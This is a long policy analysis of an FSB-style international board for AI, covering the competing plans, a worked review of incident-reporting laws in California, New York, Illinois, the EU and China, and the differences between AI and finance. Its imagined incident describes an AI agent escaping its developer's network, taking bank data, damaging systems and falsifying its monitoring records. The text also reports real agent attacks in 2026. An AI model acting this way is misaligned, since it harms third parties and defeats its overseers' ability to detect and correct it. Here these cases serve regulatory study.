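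The FSB could convene its members in such a case, and it sometimes writes standards, but it has no power to verify what a private company is doing. The UN institution would also have a broader membership of 193 states, so it could represent the poorer countries that the FSB leaves out, but it would reach agreement much more slowly. According to IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, the version backed by Finland and Norway includes mandatory risk assessments before release and independent evaluations. More than 30 leaders supported an international AI agency by the end of October, according to LaForge and Orr. On the day of the joint statement, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

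The article in IPS Journal, whose author was chief of staff at the OECD and its envoy to the G20, recommends starting from the problem to be solved, as governments did when they created the FATF and, after the oil shocks of the 1970s, the International Energy Agency. It also cites the OECD's agreement on a minimum corporate tax of 15%, which brought many countries into one framework but lost US support when Trump returned to office.

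Britain plans to work through the G20, which sponsors the FSB. On 30 November the Prime Minister's Office announced, in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would commit governments to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It could exist without a new organisation, but it could also lead to one, as the G20's London summit of 2009 led to the FSB.

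In an interview with Politico in November, FSB chair Andrew Bailey called for more international testing of AI and for access to the most advanced models, according to Lebanon24's *مثل تربية الأطفال... رئيس بنك إنكلترا يدعو إلى وضع حدود للذكاء الاصطناعي*. He said he would press for both as chair. He wanted governments to understand the technology better and coordinate with one another, and thought regulation might come later. Bailey can raise the subject with finance ministers, but the FSB's mandate does not extend to AI developers.

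### What the plans borrow

The plans that draw most openly on the FSB have taken quite different things from it.

| Plan | Who belongs | Main work | Pressure | What it shares with the FSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Stability Board (Fay) | Regulators, with companies and civil society contributing | Coordinate standards and watch for dangers | Persuasion | Coordination, search for vulnerabilities, adaptable standards |
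| Geotechnology Stability Board (Bremmer and Suleyman) | Regulators and standard-setters, dealing directly with large companies | Prevent and contain AI crises | Backing of governments | Concern for the whole system and for systemically important firms |
| Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (Special Competitive Studies Project) | Governments and companies | Limit misuse and harm | Peer review | Peer review, tie to the G20 |
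| Technology stability board (Carney and Solomon) | Unsettled; talks with G7 and G20 ministers | Coordination, and in Solomon's account testing before release | Unsettled | Coordination |
| AI stability organisation (Trager) | Countries | Write standards and certify countries | Limits on trade in AI | Founding without a treaty, review of countries' rules |

A closer copy of the FSB would start with the bodies that already exist. The AI security institutes, the European Commission's AI Office, the chairs of the technical standards committees and the OECD would have seats, along with the ministries that can propose laws. The network of testing institutes was formed after Fay, Bremmer and Suleyman, and Schmidt's think tank made their proposals. In their public remarks in September, Carney and Solomon did not specify how a new board would work with it.

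Under a rule like the one in the FSB's Charter, if the members of such a board noticed that nobody had agreed how much hacking ability a model may have before it needs extra safeguards, they would first ask whether the testing network could write that standard. They would draft it themselves only if no single body could. National authorities would then test models against the standard and decide under their own laws whether the models could be released. Officials from other countries would examine whether those laws were adequate.

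## A worked example: reviewing countries' AI incident-reporting rules

No coordinating board for AI exists, so the review below only illustrates how one might work. It applies the FSB's method to the rules under which AI developers report serious incidents to governments. These rules make a good example because they are new and differ from place to place, and because the FSB has already worked on much the same problem in finance.

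### How the FSB dealt with cyber incidents

A bank that suffers a cyber attack usually has to tell its regulator, and a bank that operates in ten countries may have to tell ten regulators. In 2021 the FSB found that countries and sectors disagreed about what a firm should report, according to Finextra's *FSB bids for greater convergence in cyber incident reporting*. The bank therefore fills in several different forms while it is trying to restore its systems.

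The FSB consulted on a remedy in late 2022. It received 22 written replies, and many respondents agreed with its list of six kinds of practical difficulty (FSB 2023). In April 2023 it published *Recommendations to Achieve Greater Convergence in Cyber Incident Reporting*. It also published a longer glossary, because authorities that use the word "incident" differently cannot compare their reports. As usual, the FSB left authorities and firms to decide which recommendations to adopt. It also proposed a common reporting form, which a group of officials and firms spent 18 months developing.

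The result was the FSB's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025). A FIRE report has four parts, which cover who is reporting to whom, what happened, how much damage it did, and what caused it. The format defines 87 items of information. Authorities may leave out 39, but a country that adopts the format in full must collect the other 48 at some stage. A bank sends a short initial report, then intermediate ones, then a final one with the cause and the lessons. It can address one report to several authorities, and each can see who else received it. An authority can also forward the report to another with which it has an agreement. The FSB also published a machine-readable version so that software can check and compare reports.

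Under FIRE, each authority keeps its own deadline for reporting and its own threshold for which incidents banks must report, and the FSB collects no reports itself. The FSB says that firms commenting on the draft broadly supported this flexibility. The flexibility makes adoption easier, but there is little evidence of adoption so far. The BIS's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2026), a summary from February of that year, names no authority that uses the format. The FSB will hold a workshop in 2027 to ask authorities and firms about their experience. It has pointed out that firms could use FIRE to translate between the forms they already fill in, even if no country adopted it.

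### The rules for AI incidents

Three American states have passed reporting laws for frontier AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) take effect on 1 January 2027.

All three define a "critical safety incident" in nearly the same words. There are four kinds:

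- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training has set inside it), and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- harm results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

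The EU's definition is broader in some ways. As DLA Piper (2025) quotes it, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report such incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The European Commission (2025) treats this duty separately from Article 73, which covers high-risk systems.

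The Act sets no deadline in days for reporting incidents involving general-purpose models. The EU's voluntary code of practice requires signatories to report "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, and sets a deadline for each kind of incident. In November 2025 the Commission published a reporting form to match the code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

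China's main reporting duty comes from cybersecurity rules that its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, tightened in November 2025. They apply to whoever runs the damaged network, whether or not AI caused the damage. Separate rules from 2023 require providers of generative AI to report illegal content they discover.

The OECD has a common framework for describing AI incidents, which any government may adopt. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) collected 88 possible questions from four existing databases and classification schemes and kept 29, seven of them mandatory. The framework also covers "hazards", events that could plausibly have led to harm but did not.

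| Rule | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | The four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, if the model has a link to New York | The same four kinds | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, large developers only |
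| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | The same four kinds | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | State emergency agency and attorney general | Civil penalties |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days for signatories of the code | AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
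| China, cybersecurity measures | Whoever runs the affected network | Attacks and failures above a set size | 4 hours in most cases, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Cyberspace authorities; for critical infrastructure, the police and sector regulator | Fines under the Cybersecurity Law |
| OECD framework | Anyone, voluntarily | Harms and hazards | None | Authorities that adopt it, or the OECD's incident monitor | None |

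Under all three American laws, a developer that finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A "large" developer has annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company with a frontier model must report too, but the California and New York laws set no fine for failing to. The EU generally presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk. That is a tenth of the American threshold, so some models fall under the EU's rules alone.

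### An imaginary incident

Suppose a large American developer has offices in San Francisco and New York and customers in Illinois and Europe. On Monday 1 March 2027, one of its AI agents escapes through a flaw in the company's network while doing routine programming work. It copies customer data from an Irish bank and stops the bank's payments for a day. It also damages the booking system of a logistics company in Shanghai, which loses 6 million yuan (under $1 million). Nobody is hurt, and total losses come to about $40 million. On 3 March the developer's engineers recognise their own model in the logs. On 8 March they discover that the agent had falsified the records they used to monitor it.

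The victims report first. The logistics company has four hours to tell the local cyberspace authority because its loss exceeds the Chinese threshold of 5 million yuan. The bank must tell its financial regulator within a day under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act. They can describe the damage but don't know that an AI agent caused it.

In Europe, the deadline for a developer that has signed the code of practice depends on how it classifies the event. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 for serious harm to property or a breach of fundamental rights. The bank's payments resumed after a day, so the developer could argue that the disruption was not irreversible and report by 8 March. A developer that has not signed the code must report without undue delay, and how long that allows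 is open to dispute.

On 3 March the developer probably has nothing to report to the three American states. No one has been injured, the weights are safe, and the damage is far below $1 billion, though a strict official might argue that smaller losses from a catastrophic danger also count. However, the falsified records may fit the fourth kind of incident, in which case a report would be due in Illinois by 11 March and in California by 23 March. In New York the developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred "or" of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. If the developer's lawyers took another week to reach a formal conclusion, it is unclear which date would start the 72 hours.

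The developer could meet every deadline by filing everything early, so the different dates create extra work but no conflict between the laws. The gap in the definition matters more, because the developer might never have had to tell an American state if the agent had attacked the same two companies without falsifying any records. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the same question of whether the attack had to be reported would have arisen under California's law, the only one of the three then in force.

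Nobody is responsible for combining the reports. California's and Illinois's laws let officials share a report with their own legislature and governor, the federal government and state agencies, but don't mention foreign authorities. The Chinese officials, who heard first, might therefore never learn the cause.

### Planning the review

The terms of reference for a thematic review might ask whether members' laws ensure that an authority able to act hears about a serious incident in time, and limit the review to general-purpose models. Agreeing on a definition of "serious incident" could take longer than anything else at this stage. In the EU and under the OECD's definition, an infringement of people's rights can be enough, while the American state laws require physical injury, enormous losses or a deceptive model. California uses two definitions in one statute, because its whistleblower chapter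 also counts the theft of model weights that leads only to property damage.

The board would also have to decide who answers for the United States. State officials receive the reports, but an international board would normally seat the federal government. Federal officials would then be describing laws that they did not write and do not enforce, and that federal law could override. The FSB already has this problem with insurance, which the states regulate without having a seat on the FSB.

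Reviewers would be harder to find than in finance. Most financial authorities have staff who deal with incident reports from banks, but few officials have received one from an AI developer. The board could borrow people from the AI security institutes, who understand the models, although many of them come from countries with no reporting law. FSB reviewers have a reason to be fair because they expect their own countries' rules to be reviewed too, and reviewers from countries with no reporting law would lack that reason.

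### Comparing and grading the rules

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine cases from safety-critical industries, provides an outline for the questionnaire. Its seven headings are the purpose of the system, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, whether harm must already have happened, enforcement, the reporter's anonymity, and what happens after a report.

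The reviewers would also want to know how many reports each authority had received and how late they were. This would be hard to find out, because all three American laws exempt the reports from public-records requests, and the annual summaries that officials must publish will contain only anonymised totals. Such totals can hide one bank among hundreds, but there are only a handful of large frontier developers, so a total of one could identify the company to anybody who follows the news. The reviewers could partly get around this by giving every member the same hypothetical incident and asking who would have had to report what, and by when.

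The FSB's peer reviews give no grades, so the board would have to borrow grading from the Basel Committee. Judged only on their texts, the four sets of rules written for frontier or general-purpose models might be graded as follows.

| Rule | Fixed deadline for developers | Covers an escape that injures nobody | Lets officials share reports abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Met | Partly met | Not met |
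| New York | Met | Partly met | Partly met |
| Illinois | Met | Partly met | Not met |
| EU | Partly met | Partly met | Met |

The EU gets only partial credit for its deadlines because they are in the voluntary code. New York's law lets officials send reports to "other governmental entities" but does not make clear whether these include foreign ones. The AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have signed confidentiality agreements.

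China would be hard to grade because its deadlines, the shortest of all, apply to the owners of damaged networks and not to the developers of the models that damaged them. A table of grades could mislead readers about China, as the FSB's crypto table did. The grades also wouldn't measure whether developers comply, so California might have a lower grade than the EU and still receive more reports.

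### Recommendations and follow-up

The board's easiest recommendation could be for the OECD to make four optional items in its reporting framework mandatory and add a shared reference number, as in FIRE. The four items are the date, the country, the name of the AI system and its developer. The questions that are already mandatory cover the title, a description, how AI was involved, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Two officials could therefore each hold a complete report of the same escape and be unable to match them. The changes would solve most of this problem. Perset and colleagues argued for agreeing on a format early, because aligning national systems after they are running would be costly.

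FIRE's sequence of reports is also worth copying. The three American laws allow a developer to amend its first report but don't require it to, so officials could receive only a few sentences written within 72 hours. But the EU's code requires follow-up reports. SC 42, the international committee on AI standards, could turn an agreed list of questions into a machine-readable standard.

A common reporting form would still achieve less for AI than it does in finance. The FSB could leave each country's reporting threshold alone because banks are already in constant contact with their supervisors. Most AI developers have no supervisor, so officials may never learn of an incident that falls outside the definition. The board would therefore have to recommend changing the definition, for instance to include any case in which a model leaves its developer's control and enters someone else's systems,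 even if nobody is hurt. It could ask the testing network to write guidance on what evidence shows that a model has deceived its developer. The network could decline, and its common guidance so far excludes tests of agents.

The definitions are in statutes, so only legislatures can change them. Legislators already copy one another's wording without an international body asking them to. Illinois took much of its law from California's and New York's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). A board could give legislators a better text to copy. It could also build on a clause in all three laws that lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal rule that officials have approved. Extending the clause to approved foreign rules would let one report satisfy several governments. The Commission has accepted a similar idea for high-risk AI in finance.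 According to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, financial firms that already report under the EU's digital resilience law would make an additional AI Act report only if an incident involved fundamental rights.

A review that began in January 2027 could be finished by the end of that year, and on the FSB's timetable its follow-up would take place in 2028 or 2029. California's first public summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's in 2029. The reviewers would therefore start with figures from at most one state and could compare all three only towards the end of the follow-up period.

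## How AI differs from finance, and whether the model still fits

Officials working on AI could copy the FSB's review procedure fairly easily, but the conditions in which governments built the FSB would be harder to reproduce. In 2009 governments already had committees that wrote rules and regulators who could enforce them, and a crisis had hurt nearly every country involved. For AI, some of these conditions exist in a weaker form and others are missing.

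### What the OECD paper takes from finance

In *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, a 2026 working paper for the OECD, Paech and Cohen argue that the two fields have enough in common for regulators to learn from the comparison. The paper draws on eighteen case studies from the 2008 crisis and the rise of digital finance, according to LSE's *Governing the digital economy demands a post-financial crisis scale of commitment* (2026). Paech and Cohen identify six problems: companies know more than their supervisors, authorities recognise systemic risks too late, rules age quickly, delay lets harmful practices become entrenched, rules may fail to have the intended effect, and countries struggle to coordinate.

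Before 2008, lenders that were not banks did about $60 trillion of bank-like business largely out of supervisors' sight, according to Paech's *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*. Paech concludes that governments should impose reporting duties before trouble starts, and that regulators should have the authority to act on a forecast of harm and should treat activities with the same risks alike, whatever their legal form.

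Paech also wants authorities to prepare for emergencies, and contrasts the improvised handling of Lehman Brothers with the more orderly treatment of Silicon Valley Bank. The second case was a little less orderly than this suggests. American officials took over Silicon Valley Bank using procedures they had ready, but two days later they invoked an emergency exception to protect deposits above the insured limit. A week after that, the Swiss government set aside its plan for Credit Suisse. Preparation gives a government more options, but the government may still improvise.

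Paech and Cohen think digital regulation is harder than financial regulation because the technology changes faster, algorithms are opaque and companies operate across many sectors. Paech adds that financial supervisors could agree on stability as their objective after 2008, whereas digital regulators have political disagreements about privacy, competition, free expression and innovation that technical work cannot settle.

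This objection is serious for a board with a remit as wide as the one Robert Fay proposed in 2019, but weaker for a board that deals only with the most dangerous abilities of frontier AI. No government wants a terrorist group to design a virus with a chatbot, or an AI agent to escape into its hospitals' computers. Governments will still argue about how likely such events are and how much to spend on preventing them, but finance ministries have similar arguments about bank failures.

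### Institutions and people

When the Financial Stability Forum first met in 1999, the Basel Committee was almost 25 years old and most countries with international banks had adopted its capital rule. The network of AI testing institutes is two years old, so an AI board that found a gap would often have no experienced committee to ask for a rule.

However, young bodies can mature inside such a board. The IAIS was five years old when the Forum began, and it did not adopt a worldwide capital standard for large insurance groups until December 2024. That precedent suggests an AI board could start before the testing network is ready, as long as nobody expects hard rules from it soon.

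National authorities' lack of legal powers over AI is a bigger obstacle. In 2009 almost every FSB member country had a supervisor that could order a bank to raise capital. Few authorities outside the EU and China have comparable powers over AI.

One reply is that the FSB, in some of its most important work, asked governments to create powers they did not have. Few countries had bail-in laws before the board's resolution standard of 2011, and many parliaments have since passed them. But those parliaments were giving one more power to agencies that already inspected banks every year, whereas an AI board would often be asking a parliament to create the agency as well.

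Central bankers were also used to working together. Central bank governors have met regularly in Basel since the 1930s, and many can cooperate without asking a minister because their institutions are legally independent. Most AI institutes sit inside government departments. The British institute had worked with its American counterpart for two years, but this did not protect its access to American models when the White House intervened in September 2026.

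In a lecture, Tharman Shanmugaratnam, Singapore's president and a former finance minister, called AI "probably the most complex collective-action challenge we have". *Toward a New Multilateralism for AI* (2025), a GW Regulatory Studies Center commentary on the lecture, suggests that cooperation will depend less on enforcement than on transparency and trust. If that is right, the institutes' lack of independence may do more harm than their lack of legal powers. Their staff have at least begun to build trust among themselves by running tests together, which is roughly how the bank supervisors began. Only their governments can give them the protection they will need from sudden policy changes.

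### The crisis that came first

The 2008 crisis forced many governments to spend public money on rescues within a few months and gave G20 leaders a reason to set up the FSB at their second summit. Supporters of a digital board have looked for a similar moment. Fay's policy brief for think tanks advising the G20 (T20 Italy, 2021) presented the pandemic as the occasion for a Digital Stability Board, which the G20 would create as it had the FSB. The G20 did not take up the idea.

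The AI incidents of 2026 were more directly relevant. Besides the withdrawal of Anthropic's models and the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. These events led to pledges and speeches, but none cost governments nearly as much as the bank rescues had, and most ministers could still treat AI as someone else's problem.

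Smaller shocks have been enough to create smaller institutions. The failure of one medium-sized bank, Herstatt, led to the Basel Committee, so the incidents of 2026 might be enough to start a modest AI board. A board that can apply real pressure may have to wait for something worse, though its supporters would prefer to build it before that happens.

### A capital ratio and a model evaluation

The Basel Committee's work is based on a bank's capital ratio, which supervisors everywhere can calculate in much the same way. The result of a model evaluation depends much more on the testers' choices, such as how they word the prompts, which tools they give the model and how many attempts they allow.

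Suppose a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a practice network each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is 2% for one attempt, 18% for ten and 64% for fifty. If a rule required extra safeguards for any model with a success rate above 10%, the same model would need them in a country that allowed ten attempts but not in one that allowed a single attempt. The institutes could agree on ten, but a criminal could try a thousand times. Someone may also discover a better prompt or tool next month, which would raise the model's measured ability even if the developer had changed nothing.

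Capital ratios are less reliable than they look, though. Banks that use their own models can reach different figures for similar loans, and in 2013 the Basel Committee found that this could move a 10% ratio up or down by as much as two percentage points at some outlier banks. The committee's 1988 accord treated loans to sound and shaky companies as equally risky, but it still gave supervisors a common minimum that they could enforce and later refine. The testing network could likewise start with a crude test, as long as every institute ran it under the same published conditions.

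Even if the institutes agreed on every detail, a harder difference between AI and finance would remain. Capital absorbs a loss whatever caused it, so a bank supervisor doesn't have to predict which loans will go bad. But a model evaluation covers only the dangers that testers thought of. A model that fails every hacking exercise may still help someone make a poison. AI regulators would therefore also need protections that work against unforeseen failures, such as a tested way to shut a model down, and those are harder to express as a ratio than capital requirements are.

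### Who can shut whom out

Foreign regulators have influence over banks because banks want to do business in their countries. In January 1987 the American and British authorities agreed on a common capital rule. Banks from other countries needed access to New York and London, which helped persuade the other members of the Basel Committee, including a reluctant Japan, to agree on the 1988 accord.

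Paech recommends using the same lever on digital companies by making market access conditional. The EU has some experience with this. Most of the leading American developers, though not Meta, signed all or part of its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025, probably because they wanted an easier relationship with a regulator that can fine them and order a model off the market.

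Conditional access is riskier to use in AI than in banking. A country can refuse a licence to one foreign bank and still have plenty of others, but refusing the best AI models may leave its companies with worse tools than their competitors abroad. In June 2026, the supplier's own government cut off access, and customers in other countries could do little about it.

This imbalance comes from where the companies are. The 29 banks on the FSB's list are headquartered in ten countries, with eight in the United States and five in China. Each of the ten governments supervises some of these banks at home and hosts branches of the others, so it can offer concessions in a negotiation and has reason to fear the talks failing. Most frontier AI developers are American or Chinese. On an AI board, Kenya, Japan or even Britain would mostly be asking the United States and China to restrain companies whose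 profits and taxes go to those two countries.

A concentrated industry has one advantage for negotiators, because an agreement between two governments and perhaps a dozen companies would cover most of the danger. Other countries also have more leverage than the list of developers suggests, since several of them could withhold equipment and materials that chip makers need, as Robert Trager's plan assumes.

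How well such pressure works is open to dispute. Muhammad Amir notes in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, a commentary for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, that within a year of Washington restricting chip exports, the Chinese company SMIC was producing advanced chips for a Huawei phone. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own supply of chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Both could be true, since a country can produce some advanced chips and still lack enough of the best ones. Washington designed these controls to hold China back, so they do not show how China would respond to an offer of chips in return for meeting a safety standard.

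### Weapons and speed

A government may want lighter rules for its banks than its neighbours have, but it gains nothing by making them fragile. AI is different because some of its most dangerous abilities are useful to the state. A model that finds flaws in software can help a hospital repair its systems or an intelligence agency break into a foreign ministry.

Military value also makes information harder to share. A bank supervisor can show foreign colleagues a bank's confidential figures at little risk to national security, but a rival government could learn from detailed hacking test results which attacks to expect and which defences have failed. An AI board's equivalent of the FSB's vulnerabilities committee might therefore receive only the least important findings.

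Amir thinks this rivalry rules out a coordinated pause in AI development, because each side would have to give up an advantage without knowing whether the other had done the same. But he argues that some restraints, such as requiring a human to authorise lethal force or having a direct line for emergencies, benefit a country whatever its rivals do. He writes that a military whose systems escalate a conflict without permission "endangers itself first".

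The argument is convincing for the emergency line but less so for human control, because a commander facing weapons that react in seconds may lose by waiting for a person to decide. The value of keeping a person in control depends partly on whether the enemy does the same.

Another way around the problem is to leave out military AI, as Trager and colleagues did in their plan for civilian AI. International aviation rules have long covered civil aircraft but not military ones. Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI, because the same model may serve a bank and an army, whereas airliners and fighters are different machines. A civilian board could still set rules for the version a developer sells to the public, which is the one criminals are most likely to use.

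Another difficulty is that AI changes faster than regulators can agree on standards. The Basel Committee's members will have spent nearly 20 years on Basel III by the time they apply it in full, whereas Anthropic released a successor to Mythos within five months. Even if a numerical limit on AI abilities took only three years to negotiate, it would be based on models that nobody used any more.

Regulators can shorten the delay by negotiating a method once and letting specialists apply it. The scoring system behind the FSB's annual list of large banks works this way. Governments could also agree on how to choose the AI models that need testing and who may update the tests. Politicians would have to accept results they had not seen in advance, which is easier when the result is a modest capital surcharge than when it delays a product worth billions.

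National law doesn't avoid the problem either. Paech notes that by May 2026 EU lawmakers had agreed to postpone the AI Act's toughest duties for high-risk systems, in some cases until 2028, and to exempt systems already in use before the new deadlines. Binding rules also take time to write, and companies can build a great deal in the meantime.

### One institution or many

These differences bear on an older debate about whether one institution or several should govern AI. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for an answer in the history of trade, environmental and other agreements.

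A central institution has more political weight than several separate ones and costs less to take part in. The World Trade Organization is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided measures that might conflict with its rules. Environmental policy is spread over hundreds of agreements that sometimes work against each other. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to chemicals that turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments took decades to correct this. When there are many institutions, small countries and charities also struggle to attend every meeting, and each institution has to hire its own AI experts, who are scarce.

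However, Cihon and colleagues point out that central institutions are slow to build. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Central institutions can also be unable to adapt when the problem changes. Lobbyists need to win over only one body, and an ineffective body may block a better one. Strict rules tend to keep powerful countries out, while rules loose enough to attract everybody may achieve little.

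Forum shopping, in which a government takes an issue to whichever body suits it best, can help or hurt. Rich countries moved negotiations on intellectual property from a UN body that favoured poorer countries to the World Intellectual Property Organization and later to the WTO. But campaigners against landmines changed forums when talks stalled, and got a treaty. Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be useful but a badly designed one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They also concluded that governments should watch whether the existing bodies were organising themselves.

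Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick are more confident that governance will stay divided. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge of the rest. They think this suits AI because governments need to make progress on several problems at once, with a different group of countries for each, and cannot wait for treaties. They admit that its main weakness is the lack of a "high-level conductor" to prevent gaps and duplication.

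A coordinating board would fill that role without taking over the other institutions' work. It would reduce some of the problems of fragmentation, because members could compare work plans in one place and small countries could follow one agenda. It would also be more resilient than a single AI agency, since the testing institutes and standards committees would carry on if the board failed. But the board would not have the WTO's power. A country that disliked its advice could take the issue to another forum, just as large members of the Basel Committee have delayed rules they had agreed to.

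The board's value therefore depends on whether the existing bodies would coordinate without it. Cihon and colleagues suggested looking for conflicts between the bodies' rules, for active cooperation, and for signs that the bodies were filling gaps themselves. Six years later, the bodies cooperate to some extent, as the testing network and NIST do. The gaps are a bigger problem, because none of these bodies has set a common limit on dangerous abilities or taken on reviewing countries' laws. A board could at least assign such tasks, as the FSB did when it and the Basel Committee divided the work on large banks.

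### Soft rules first, or binding rules with verification

Some critics think coordination is the wrong goal. In *Beyond the Paradox*, a reply to Bremmer and Suleyman's plan, the British charity One World Trust endorses their idea of a Geotechnology Stability Board but doubts that a body that mainly responds to crises will be enough. The charity wants strong enforcement and a convention that covers all the institutions involved, and it would even explore a world federal government as a distant option. It relies on Bremmer and Suleyman's own point that AI safety depends on the weakest participant because a "single breakout algorithm could cause untold damage".

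If that is literally true, a voluntary board is of little use. The financial system is considerably safer when three-quarters of members apply Basel III, but nine careful AI developers cannot undo the damage done by a tenth. Much depends on how likely the damage is. If ten developers each have a 5% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 40%. If eight of them adopt safeguards that cut their own risk to 1%, the total falls to about 17%, and if all ten do so it falls to just under 10%. In this example, partial compliance removes more than half of the risk, although the two holdouts account for most of what is left. It would help much less if the holdouts were the most reckless developers.

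A binding treaty would not solve the problem by itself, because someone has to check that countries obey it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is legally binding but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining. The Basel Committee's rules are not binding, yet its assessors have closely examined how every member country has adopted them. Amir doubts that inspectors could examine AI models as they examine nuclear reactors. Inspectors could probably find the largest training runs, which need huge amounts of chips and electricity, but a copied model can run in many places.

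Supporters of a softer approach reply that governments can set up a weak body quickly and strengthen it later. Klein and Patrick expect AI governance to start with non-binding agreements for this reason, and Cihon and colleagues note that successful institutions often gain members and stronger commitments over time.

The Financial Stability Forum supports the first half of this reply. It met within about two months of Tietmeyer's report, and no parliament had to approve it. Its later history is less encouraging, because its powers hardly changed for almost ten years and it did not close the regulatory gaps that AIG fell through. Governments strengthened it only after the crisis it was supposed to prevent, and even then they did not make its decisions binding. If an AI board followed the same path, it would be ready quickly but would gain new powers only after a disaster.

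Other bodies have grown stronger without waiting for a crisis. The FATF, which the G7 created in 1989, published its first list of uncooperative countries and territories in 2000, a year before the September 11 attacks. Its members could put pressure on outsiders because they controlled the banking centres that outsiders needed. The founders of an AI board could improve its chances of growing stronger by setting a date in advance to review its powers, one of the safeguards against rigid institutions that Cihon and colleagues recommend. They would also need to decide early what members could withhold from countries that refused to take part.

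A weak board could do harm if governments used it as an excuse to avoid stronger measures. Having no board seems worse, since no binding treaty is close to completion. Even Trager, whose plan is much stricter, wants governments to begin with a declaration.

### The United States and China in 2026

The American government opposed new AI institutions for most of 2026. Before a G20 meeting in North Carolina on 1 September, a White House official said the United States would urge members not to create any, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public safety. The American presidency is also trying to shrink the G20, which was eager to create the Financial Stability Board in 2009. It has cut the forum's 16 working groups to four tracks and centred the agenda on deregulation, energy and technology,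 according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. It did not invite the heads of the IMF and the World Bank to the leaders' summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to HuffPost Greece's *Χωρίς ΔΝΤ και Παγκόσμια Τράπεζα η σύνοδος κορυφής των G20*.

The United States has blocked a body of this kind before and then joined a milder version. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. According to Cihon and colleagues, an American veto at the G7 in 2019 moved the talks to the OECD, where they led to the Global Partnership on AI, a voluntary forum that the United States joined in 2020. Michael Kratsios, who was then the country's chief technology officer and explained that decision to the press, was one of the hosts in North Carolina. The Trump administration has kept its seats in the FSB and the testing network, so it might accept a wider role for the network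 more easily than a new organisation.

American talks with China have moved faster. In May, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI. Bessent said they would set up a protocol, partly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September they agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said they also agreed to speak of "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

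Bessent expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and to do so by their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, The Straits Times reported. Afterwards he reported an agreement that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. In its own account, China promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

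This is more than most observers would have predicted a year earlier, but there are few details. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the agreement on incidents defines an "incident" and who will answer at each end. California and EU laws define the term very differently. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

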